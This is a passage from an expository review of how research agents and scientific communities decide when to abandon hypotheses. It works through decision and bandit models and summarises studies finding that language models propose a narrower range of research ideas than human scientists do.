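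The human record also supports the argument by Bisht and colleagues for comparing agents with science as a whole. The 14 papers that the medical journals rejected still appeared elsewhere. Continental drift kept supporters in Europe and South Africa while most Americans dismissed it, and Marshall and Warren published in *The Lancet* after the Australian meeting refused them. If five reviewers would each wrongly reject a good idea half the time, the chance that all five reject it is about 3% if they judge independently and 50% if they always agree. An agent that judged each idea as well as the average human reviewer could therefore still lose far more good ideas than science does, if no second agent that judged differently reconsidered the ideas it dropped.

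## Mathematical models of when to abandon a hypothesis

In simple cases, a searcher can calculate how many failed tests to accept before abandoning a hypothesis. The answer depends on the resources a test takes, how often the test detects a true hypothesis, the value of success, and the searcher's initial probability that the hypothesis is true. Similar calculations apply to a searcher with many hypotheses and to a community of searchers who learn from each other's results.

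### One searcher and one hypothesis

Suppose a test takes 2 units of effort and gives a positive result for 60% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Detecting a true hypothesis is worth 100 units. If the hypothesis has probability *p* of being true, the average gain from a test is 100 × 0.6 × *p*, or 60*p*. The test is worth running when 60*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 3.3%. This ignores the effort of following up false positives.

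A test fails 40% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 95% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The searcher keeps testing until a test succeeds or the probability that the hypothesis is true drops below 3.3%.

| Starting probability | After one failure | After two failures | Failures before stopping | Share of true hypotheses found |
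|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | never tested | never tested | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 2.2% | stopped | 1 | 60% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 2 | 84% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 15.1% | 4 | 97% |

The searcher applies the same rule and test to both kinds of hypothesis, but drops an unconventional one after one or two failures and gives a conventional one four chances. This is sensible if the starting probabilities are right, because one bad result is enough reason to drop a hypothesis that started with a 5% probability of being true.

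When the consensus prior is lower than the evidence supports, searchers can abandon a hypothesis too early, and a small difference in the prior can greatly change how much they lose. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and testing it up to twice yields an average net gain of 4.6 units. A searcher who puts the chance at 5% stops after one test and still gains 4.0 on average, but one who puts it at 3% never runs a test and gains nothing.

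The threshold depends on the cost of testing and of following up false alarms. If a test cost 0.5 units instead of 2, it would be worth running at any probability above 0.8%, and the hypothesis that started at 3% would get two tests. If following up a false alarm cost 20 units, the threshold would rise to 4.9%, and the hypothesis that started at 10% would get only one test.

The calculation also assumes that tests fail independently and that the searcher knows how reliable they are. Neither assumption holds if an agent's code sometimes doesn't implement the idea correctly. Suppose half of the agent's implementations hide a real effect, so that each test detects only 30% of true hypotheses. Two independent tests would then find 51% of them, not 84%. A single failure should lower the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 7.6%, but an agent that trusts its code would lower it to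 4.5%. If the second test reuses the faulty code, its failure adds almost no information.

### Many hypotheses and a limited budget

An agent usually has to divide one budget among many hypotheses. Mathematicians model this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine has an unknown average payoff, each pull gives one noisy result, and the player wants the highest total payoff. A player who always chooses the machine with the best record can get stuck on a mediocre one, because they never return to a better machine that paid badly on its first pull.

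An upper-confidence-bound rule reduces this risk by adding a bonus for uncertainty. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, use a version that chooses the option with the highest value of

predicted payoff + κ × standard deviation of the prediction,

where κ sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. Suppose a familiar idea has a predicted payoff of 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and an odd idea has a predicted payoff of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If κ is 1, the totals are 72 and 70, so the familiar idea gets the next test. If κ is 2, they are 74 and 80, and the odd idea gets it. A pipeline that ranks ideas by a single score, with no estimate of uncertainty, is in effect setting κ to zero.

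The bonus can't help if the model is confident that the odd idea is bad. If both standard deviations are 2, the familiar idea stays ahead at every value of κ. A common alternative calculates the bonus from the number of tests, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it chooses the option with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of tests so far and *n* is the number spent on that option. Suppose that, after 100 tests, one idea has averaged 0.6 over 90 of them and another has averaged 0.3 over the other 10. Their totals are 0.92 and 1.26, so the idea with the worse record gets the next test.

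Under this bandit rule, a single bad result doesn't eliminate an idea, because an option's bonus slowly grows while the searcher tests others, though the wait for another test may be long. But the rule has to try every option at least once, which is impossible for an agent with 10,000 hypotheses and money for 50 experiments. Such an agent must first filter its hypotheses, and a filter based on the consensus prior can still remove an unconventional idea before it is tested.

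Successive halving is a cheaper rule that does prune. It gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one candidate remains. Machine learning researchers use it to choose settings for training runs because a poor run often looks poor early. It fails when learning curves cross, meaning that a candidate that starts badly later overtakes the others. Suppose four ideas would reach these scores if the searcher kept working on them:

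| Idea | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 54 | 62 |
| C | 40 | 48 | 53 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 75 |

The searcher runs all four ideas for an hour and drops C and D. After another hour it drops B, and it spends two more hours on A. This takes 8 hours, compared with 16 for running every idea to the end, but it selects A, the third-best idea. D, the best, ranked last after the first hour. A first round of two hours would still eliminate D and would raise the total to 12 hours. D would survive only if the first round lasted until D's curve had crossed B's, and that would use up much of the time saved.

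Neural networks followed a curve like D's, since their advantage in image recognition appeared only with very large collections of photographs. Unconventional ideas may often start slowly because they lack the working code and years of tuning that established methods have. How much this matters for research agents depends on how often curves cross in a given field, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

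### When a long shot should come first

Ranking hypotheses by expected value can put them in the wrong order. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a company that needs a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one technology. Developing the first, alpha, costs 15 and takes one period. It saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing the second, omega, costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha has an expected value of 55.5, and developing only omega has an expected value of 19.7.

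The company should develop omega first, even though alpha looks better by every usual standard. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A company that starts with alpha and saves 100 has no reason to go on to omega, so it never finds out whether omega would have saved 240. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, a difference of less than 1%. The example therefore shows that the obvious order can be wrong, but not that choosing it loses much money.

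Weitzman's general solution gives each option a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and investigating the option. The searcher investigates options in order of reservation price, starting with the highest, and stops when the best reward found so far exceeds every remaining price. Suppose an option costs *c* to investigate, yields a reward *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and is worth more on average than it costs. Without interest, its reservation price is

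*R* − *c*/*p*.

Two ideas that each cost 2 to test and have an expected net gain of 8 can have different reservation prices. The safe one has a 50% chance of a reward of 20, so its reservation price is 16. The long shot has a 5% chance of a reward of 200, so its reservation price is 160 and it should be tested first. The severity of a bad result doesn't affect the order, because the searcher can always reject it. An LLM judge that marks an idea down for a high risk of failure would therefore be using the wrong criterion, unless its scores give enough credit for the size of the possible reward.

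If every success is worth the same, the rule selects the idea with the best chance of success per unit of cost, which will usually be a conventional one. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If the agent thinks the long shot has a 0.5% chance when the true figure is 5%, it expects an average reward of 1 from a test that costs 2. The reservation price falls from 160 to −1, and the agent never tests the idea.

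Weitzman notes that his model omits features such as parallel research, correlated rewards, and quitting a project partway through. The model also counts only the best reward. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out that in many applications the searcher benefits from everything it finds. A laboratory that discovers two unrelated drugs can use both, so an early success doesn't make the other search pointless, and the case for starting with the long shot is weaker. Weitzman's result applies best when several hypotheses compete to solve the same problem.

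### Dividing the work in a community

A research community should often work on several approaches at once, even if everyone agrees which is best. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, which is less promising. If every chemist rationally picks crystallography, the community fails whenever only guesswork would have worked.

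Kitcher gives each method a maximum probability of success, which the community approaches as more people use the method. In one version, *n* people using a method with a maximum of *p* succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* sets how quickly the probability rises as people are added. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and the maximum is 60% for crystallography and 30% for guesswork. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the community's probability of success is the sum of the probabilities for the two methods.

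If all 20 chemists use crystallography, they have a 59% chance of finding the structure. The best division puts 12 on crystallography and 8 on guesswork, which raises the chance to 79%. The split helps because the last few people on crystallography add almost nothing, so they can add much more as the first few on guesswork. With these numbers, it would be worth moving one chemist to guesswork as long as its maximum chance of success was above about 1.3%.

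Selfish scientists can come close to this division. Kitcher supposes that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will move to guesswork because they would compete with fewer people for the prize. In the example they settle at 15 and 5, which gives the community a 76% chance of success. Kitcher also describes a case where selfishness fails to divide the community. If a method is useless until enough people work on it, nobody gains by switching alone, and a large community can stay on one method. A laboratory director can solve this problem by switching a whole team at once.

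The chemists in this model know each method's prospects and how many colleagues are using it. On the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of such models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They conclude that the models do not support the claim that competition for priority produces the best division of work. The argument for dividing the work doesn't depend on that claim, since it needs only diminishing returns and some chance that the less popular method is right.

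Research agents have no desire for prizes unless a designer builds in something similar. Copies of one model with the same instructions are more like Kitcher's rational chemists, and would tend to choose the same method. But someone who runs a thousand agents can assign some of them to the less promising approach, which would be hard to do with a thousand professors.

The earlier example shows how much a shared prior matters. If 100 agents all give a hypothesis a 3% chance, none of them tests it, and the community does no better than a single agent. If ten of them instead give it a 10% chance, those ten test it. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that at least one of these independent tests detects it is over 99.9%.

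Running all ten tests at once would be wasteful, however, because it would use 20 units to test a hypothesis that is worth only 10 on average (a 10% chance of being worth 100). If the hypothesis is false, there is also a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The ten agents would do better to test one at a time, share the results, and stop after two failures. That policy gains 4.6 units on average if the true probability is 10%, and loses 1.3 if it is 3%. A few dissenting agents can therefore protect against a consensus prior that is too low, with only a small expected loss if the consensus is right, provided that they share their results.

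### How long disagreement should last

Sharing results can also make a whole community give up too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a two-armed bandit model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model in terms of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors all know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

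Suppose doctors can learn about a new drug only by using it. One of them thinks there is a 51% chance that it is better than the old drug, then sees it work for 490 of 1,000 patients. Bayes' rule lowers that belief to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. Even if the new drug is better, it will work for 490 or fewer of 1,000 patients about a quarter of the time. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, everyone may switch back, and then no one collects the evidence that could correct the mistake.

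Zollman compared networks in which every doctor sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The sparse networks took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better drug, because a run of unlucky results in one place didn't reach everyone. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. As quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warned that combining limited communication with extreme starting beliefs makes the disagreement last too long and works worse than either alone.

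Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks usually had little or no benefit. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, doctors in a fully connected network chose correctly 99.12% of the time and those in a ring 100%, but doctors in the ring took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 in the fully connected network. Cutting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options.

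This is a serious objection to isolating research agents from one another, but not to having them pursue a range of approaches. Rosenstock and colleagues found that all the models they discuss support the need for temporary diversity. They argue that a community can maintain this diversity without hiding data, either by having some stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing both options or by requiring a minimum amount of evidence before anyone gives up on an option. In a related model where each member sometimes tries the option that looks worse, fully connected networks can do better than rings.

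Researchers still disagree about how much of a group's success diversity explains. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions, from individual inertia to noisy communication, work by increasing diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is the decisive factor. Both papers rely on models of idealised groups, and a real field may not resemble any of them.

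He and colleagues tested this with language models. Groups of sixteen agents, all running the same OpenAI model, spent fifteen rounds looking for the highest payoff on a grid, and each agent saw the results of three neighbours. In an earlier experiment with people, groups in better-connected networks had earned more, contrary to what a simulation had predicted. The agents showed no significant effect of this kind by default, but it appeared when the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to choose the first square at random. That instruction also raised the groups' payoffs by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Searching a grid is much simpler than doing science, but the result suggests that giving similar agents different starting points may matter more than controlling who talks to whom. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) run a population of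 about ten thousand research agents, and their paper, *A Society of Researchers*, lists as an open problem how often such agents should communicate.

The agents in most of these models also have very simple beliefs. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) compares agents that track several theories, and how well the evidence supports each, with agents that hold a single set of predictions. When the evidence turns against the accepted theory, the agents with several theories become uncertain for a while and then switch. The others only adjust their estimates, with no distinct point at which they change explanations. A research agent that records one running score for its favourite hypothesis might have the same limitation, whereas Adam, the yeast-genetics robot, kept a probability for each competing hypothesis.

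### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

A community may also stop pursuing unconventional ideas because nobody rewards them, even if its members judge the probabilities correctly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between authors and reviewers, each of whom may be a person or a machine. Authors choose between safe work, designed to get accepted, and exploratory work, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and relying on signals of quality that take little effort to check, such as familiar presentation or an automated score.

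Let *x* be the share of authors doing safe work and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signals. The extra payoff an author gets from safe work is *a* + *by*, and the extra payoff a reviewer gets from relying on superficial signals is *c* + *dx*. *b* is positive if superficial reviewing makes safe work more attractive, and *d* is positive if safe work makes superficial reviewing more attractive, for example by giving reviewers more papers to read. In each group, the strategy with the higher payoff gradually spreads.

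The community has two stable outcomes if *b* and *d* are positive and

*a* < 0 < *a* + *b* and *c* < 0 < *c* + *d*.

The condition on *a* and *b* means that authors do better by exploring when all reviewers are careful, and by playing safe when all reviewers are superficial. The condition on *c* and *d* means that reviewers do better by reviewing carefully when all authors explore, and by relying on signals that take little effort to check when all authors play safe. Under these conditions, the community ends up with either exploratory authors and careful reviewers or safe authors and superficial reviewers, depending on where it starts and how quickly each group adapts. In the second, bad outcome, no author or reviewer gains by changing alone.

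In the worked example, acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, while safe work subtracts 0.1 and exploratory work subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of safe ones, and superficial reviewers have the opposite rates. The author's extra payoff from safe work is then −0.1 + 0.4*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, so authors prefer safe work once *y* exceeds a quarter. Liu and colleagues set the reviewer's extra payoff from superficial reviewing at −0.2 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of authors who do safe work, so it becomes positive once *x* exceeds half. Authors can therefore begin to abandon exploratory work while most reviewing is still careful.

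Both outcomes accept 65% of submissions, so counting publications would not distinguish them. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and a safe one 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the good outcome and 0.39 in the bad one. This ranking depends on the assumed values. When Liu and colleagues set the value of a safe paper at 1.2, the bad outcome produced 0.78 per submission, although the authors and reviewers in the model behaved as before.

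Liu and colleagues also calculate that permanently assigning careful reviewers to more than 75% of papers would move a community out of the bad outcome, as would a large enough payment for careful reviewing. A temporary payment can also work if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed for the new habits to persist without it. The good outcome can also collapse if safe papers are much faster to produce. When safe authors could submit twice as many papers as exploratory ones, safe work was more rewarding even if every reviewer was careful. This is a plausible risk with research agents, which can write papers in hours.

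Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely the bad outcome is. Nobody has measured how much superficial reviewing changes what authors work on, or how much safe work changes how carefully reviewers read. "Exploratory" is also a broader category than "unconventional", since a project can be risky without contradicting the literature.

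The good outcome also depends on careful reviewers favouring exploratory work. In the example, their acceptance rate for exploratory work must be more than 10 percentage points higher than for safe work, to make up for its extra cost. If they accepted both kinds equally often, authors would prefer safe work no matter how careful the reviewing was, and the good outcome would no longer be stable. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, however, human experts gave highly novel proposals lower scores.

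## Experiments on the range of hypotheses that models propose

A search rule can only choose among the hypotheses that a model proposes. Several experiments have compared the ideas that models propose with those that researchers publish. Most found that models cover a narrower range, but the size of the gap depends on the measure and the task.

### How researchers measure diversity

The most common method uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and researchers average it over every pair of ideas in a set.

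The average distance between ideas can hide rare exceptions. Suppose 99 ideas are all 0.3 apart, and one odd idea is 0.9 from each of the others. The average distance is 0.312, barely more than the 0.300 it would be without the odd idea, which may be the only unconventional one. Embeddings also depend on topic, format and writing style, so two different ideas about the same topic can have very similar embeddings.

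Researchers can instead sort ideas into categories and calculate the entropy, which is higher when the ideas are spread more evenly. If there are *k* categories and *pᵢ* is the share of ideas in category *i*, the normalised entropy is

−(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *k*.

The score is 0 if every idea falls into one category and 1 if all categories are equally common. With seven categories, a set of ideas scores 0.82 if half fall into one category and the rest are spread evenly over the other six. Two ideas in the same category count as identical, even if they contradict each other, and the score depends on the choice of categories.

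Taking the exponential of the entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, also gives an effective number of distinct ideas. Ten hypotheses split evenly between two ideas score 2.0. Eight copies of one idea plus two unique ideas score 1.9, so two very different sets can have almost the same score. The Vendi score extends this to sets without categories. It divides the table of similarities between all pairs of ideas by the number of ideas, then applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the result. Ten identical texts score 1, and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10.

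None of these measures shows how conventional the ideas are. In 1925, ten variations on continental drift would have scored lower than ten different orthodox theories of how mountains form.

### Ideas generated from the same papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 155 research areas in 12 fields from medicine to sociology. Each run started from five related papers. Tang and Yang ran each of five frameworks, including versions of The AI Scientist and Google's co-scientist, with five language models. One framework just asked the model for an idea, while the other four could also search for papers available at the time. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one told the agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

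Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area, and compared it with the breadth of the human seed papers. They also measured how far each idea was from the average of its five seed papers, and compared this with the distance for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

| | Breadth: AI | Breadth: human | Distance from seeds: AI | Distance from seeds: human |
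|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Single prompt, no search | 0.546 | 0.599 | 0.265 | 0.410 |
| Agent Laboratory framework | 0.541 | 0.599 | 0.382 | 0.410 |
| ResearchAgent framework | 0.570 | 0.599 | 0.313 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.337 | 0.410 |

The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers. They were narrower in every field except mathematics, and closer to the seed papers in all 12 fields. Even between ideas from different models, the average distance was 0.570, below the human figure.

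The only large model of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth. The other four were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One large model isn't enough to establish a trend, but this result is evidence against the idea that the gap comes only from using weak models.

The gap in distance from the seed papers (0.322 versus 0.410) is harder to interpret, because some of it probably comes from differences in how models and human authors used those papers. A model reads all five before proposing an idea, so its idea will naturally fall near their average. A human author who cites one of the five may never have read the other four, or may have cited it only for a minor technical point. The breadth comparison doesn't have this problem, but it compares ideas that a few models wrote in a fixed format with papers by thousands of authors.

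Tang and Yang also used a model to split each idea into a research question and a method. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a question that was absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% had a new method. This suggests the agents mostly look for new ways to study existing questions. However, an unconventional hypothesis can be a new answer to an old question. Doctors had long asked what causes stomach ulcers, so Marshall and Warren's question would not have counted as new.

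Another of their tests has a similar limitation. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords in each field, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. An agent could score poorly because it repeats old topics or because it pursues topics that the field is ignoring. Repetition is the more likely explanation, since the same ideas stayed close to their seed papers.

### The kinds of ideas that models favour

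Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at which kinds of ideas are missing from models' proposals. They collected 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a model to extract the main idea and identify four to eight earlier papers that the paper built on. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had each model propose an idea. Another model sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven categories of motivation and seven of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

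| | Human ideas | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

These differences are much larger than the ones Tang and Yang found. Out of 1,000 human ideas, 879 had some motivation other than connecting separate lines of work. A model would need to generate about 1,700 to 2,500 ideas to produce as many of these. Generating the extra ideas isn't a serious obstacle for a machine, provided that later filters don't remove them.

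Models propose some kinds of ideas less often than people do, so getting those ideas from them would take more effort. Chen and colleagues took the human ideas and those from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summarised each in a sentence, and recorded the main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb for 0.92% of the models' ideas and 9.13% of the human ones, so these models would have to generate about ten times as many ideas as people to propose the same number of replacements. Replacing something that other researchers rely on is closer to challenging a field than combining two accepted methods is, although most of these replacements are presumably modest technical changes.

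The task itself may have encouraged ideas that connect existing work, since someone who has to find a gap across six papers will naturally think about linking them. Chen and colleagues report that other prompts produced the same preference, but the models were still working from a small set of related papers. Human authors also draw on failed experiments, conversations and long-term plans. Chen and colleagues gave two models more to read, in the form of summaries of the full papers, but this moved the models' ideas slightly further from the human pattern.

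The ideas from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clustered in the same few categories, but the labelling model rated them as slightly more specific than the human ones and less generic. In an experiment by Bao and colleagues, however, reasoning models matched human authors in the diversity of their hypotheses, though they rarely proposed null hypotheses.

### Whether a second model adds anything

If one agent misses a hypothesis, another might propose it. Bisht and colleagues tested how much variety a second model adds. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model ten times per paper for a new hypothesis that extended the work. They then calculated the Vendi score, a measure of variety, for sets of ten hypotheses.

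| Set of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from one model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| One from each of ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one raised the effective number of hypotheses by only about 20% to 25%. This supports the worry that many laboratories using different models could all miss the same idea.

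However, the experiment has no human baseline. Ten biologists who each had to write one sentence extending the same paper might also have repeated each other. Models were told to propose a hypothesis that "logically extends" the paper's findings and is grounded in a gap that the paper identifies, which discouraged them from proposing that the paper was wrong. Each request was independent, so a model, unlike The AI Scientist, could not see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

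Bisht and colleagues based their experiment on *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that language models repeat themselves and each other when they answer open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these claims. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 other models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. So there was one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. In the new set, the rare ideas came largely from five models that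 sometimes offered several metaphors in one answer.

Research agents can find rare hypotheses by asking a model more often, but not hypotheses that the model never proposes. A hypothesis that appears in 1% of independent answers has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers and a 95% chance in 300. The later steps of the pipeline must still pick it out from hundreds of common ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the comparison behind the similarity figures. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically had a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median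 was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

It is still unknown whether people would give more varied answers than the models. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and the original study didn't collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind effect, which leaves open whether it exists.

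Their criticism also affects how we should read the Vendi scores from Bisht and colleagues, who used the same embedding model. Suppose ten texts all express different ideas but have a similarity of 0.70 to each other, like the metaphors. Their Vendi score would be only 3.2. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64. Ten hypotheses with that similarity between every pair would score 3.8, close to the 3.6 that Bisht and colleagues measured. Ten models could therefore score 3.6 even if each proposed a different hypothesis. Scientific hypotheses may behave differently from metaphors, so experts would have to judge which hypotheses are really the same. The experiment does show that switching models changes the embeddings only slightly more than asking one model again.

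Embedding measures can also exaggerate diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one such measure. But the effective number of ideas, based on a model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Whether the unusual ideas are any good

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared a model's research ideas with those of experts. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote the human ideas and reviewed both sets without knowing which ideas came from the model. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The study also found that the model's ideas lacked diversity. An idea can look new to a reviewer who sees it alone, even if the model has proposed nearly the same thing many times.

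The AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours on one project. When reviewers scored the resulting papers, the human ideas did better on many measures. How novel an idea looked beforehand seems to have been a poor predictor of how the research turned out.

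Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked more directly whether proposals that no human shares are overlooked opportunities. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents used six language models to write more than 90,000 proposals, and the researchers compared these with papers people published between January and August 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

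On this measure, the agents scored only 18% of the human level, which is the score the 2026 papers got when matched against each other. The agents' proposals matched the papers on problems and motivations much more often than on approaches or plans. For example, one proposal and one paper both addressed the delay from loading parts of a large model into memory. The paper's method retrained the model to reuse recently loaded parts, while the proposal's method left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. Generating 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only gradually, and they levelled off well below the human level.

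Eleven experienced reviewers then scored 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. Half the documents in each group had a counterpart in the other group. Each document received two reviews, and Zhong and colleagues converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
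| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

The proposals that no paper shared did worst in all three columns. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of "weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities".

The matching score alone couldn't support that conclusion, so the argument depends on the blind review. The benchmark defines research taste as agreement with what a community went on to publish. A proposal in 1955 that bacteria cause ulcers would have matched almost nothing in the next year's journals. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a low matching score doesn't imply low quality. In their own results, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings from reviewers.

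That review found only a small difference between the two groups of proposals. Their overall ratings differed by 1.3 points out of 100, and their expected success differed by 7.6 points, or about a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale. Each group had only 48 proposals.

The reviewers may also have shared the field's assumptions. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, experts gave lower scores to more novel proposals, so we would expect some penalty for unusual ideas even if they were just as good. The reviewers did not penalise the human papers without a match, and rated their chances of success slightly higher, but those papers described completed research. Their abstracts would often have included results, which make a strange idea easier to accept.

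Blinding was imperfect too. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Any prejudice against AI writing could explain part of the gap between proposals and papers. It can't easily explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, because reviewers identified both groups as AI-generated equally often.

An unmatched proposal isn't necessarily unconventional either. One example in *IdeaTaste*, a new way to organise stored computations when simulating societies of agents, matched no paper but doesn't contradict anything the field believes. The sample may have contained very few ideas that do.

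The average quality of unusual proposals also matters less if a few of them could be very valuable. Suppose one unmatched proposal in a hundred is excellent. A sample of 48 would contain no excellent proposals 62% of the time, and even if it contained one, the average would barely change. The review gives an agent some reason to rank unmatched proposals lower, but little reason to discard them all untested. A better experiment would carry out a random sample of unmatched proposals, as Si and colleagues did for ideas in general.

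### What causes the narrowing

Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence they found to post-training. But they tested only finished models, so their experiment can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

Karouzos and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured diversity after each stage of training. Think and Instruct, the two fully post-trained versions of Olmo 3, lost most of the original model's diversity, but at different stages.

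| Change in diversity, as a percentage of the original model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | −62 | −38 |
| After learning to prefer some answers over others | −4 | −23 |
| After reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |

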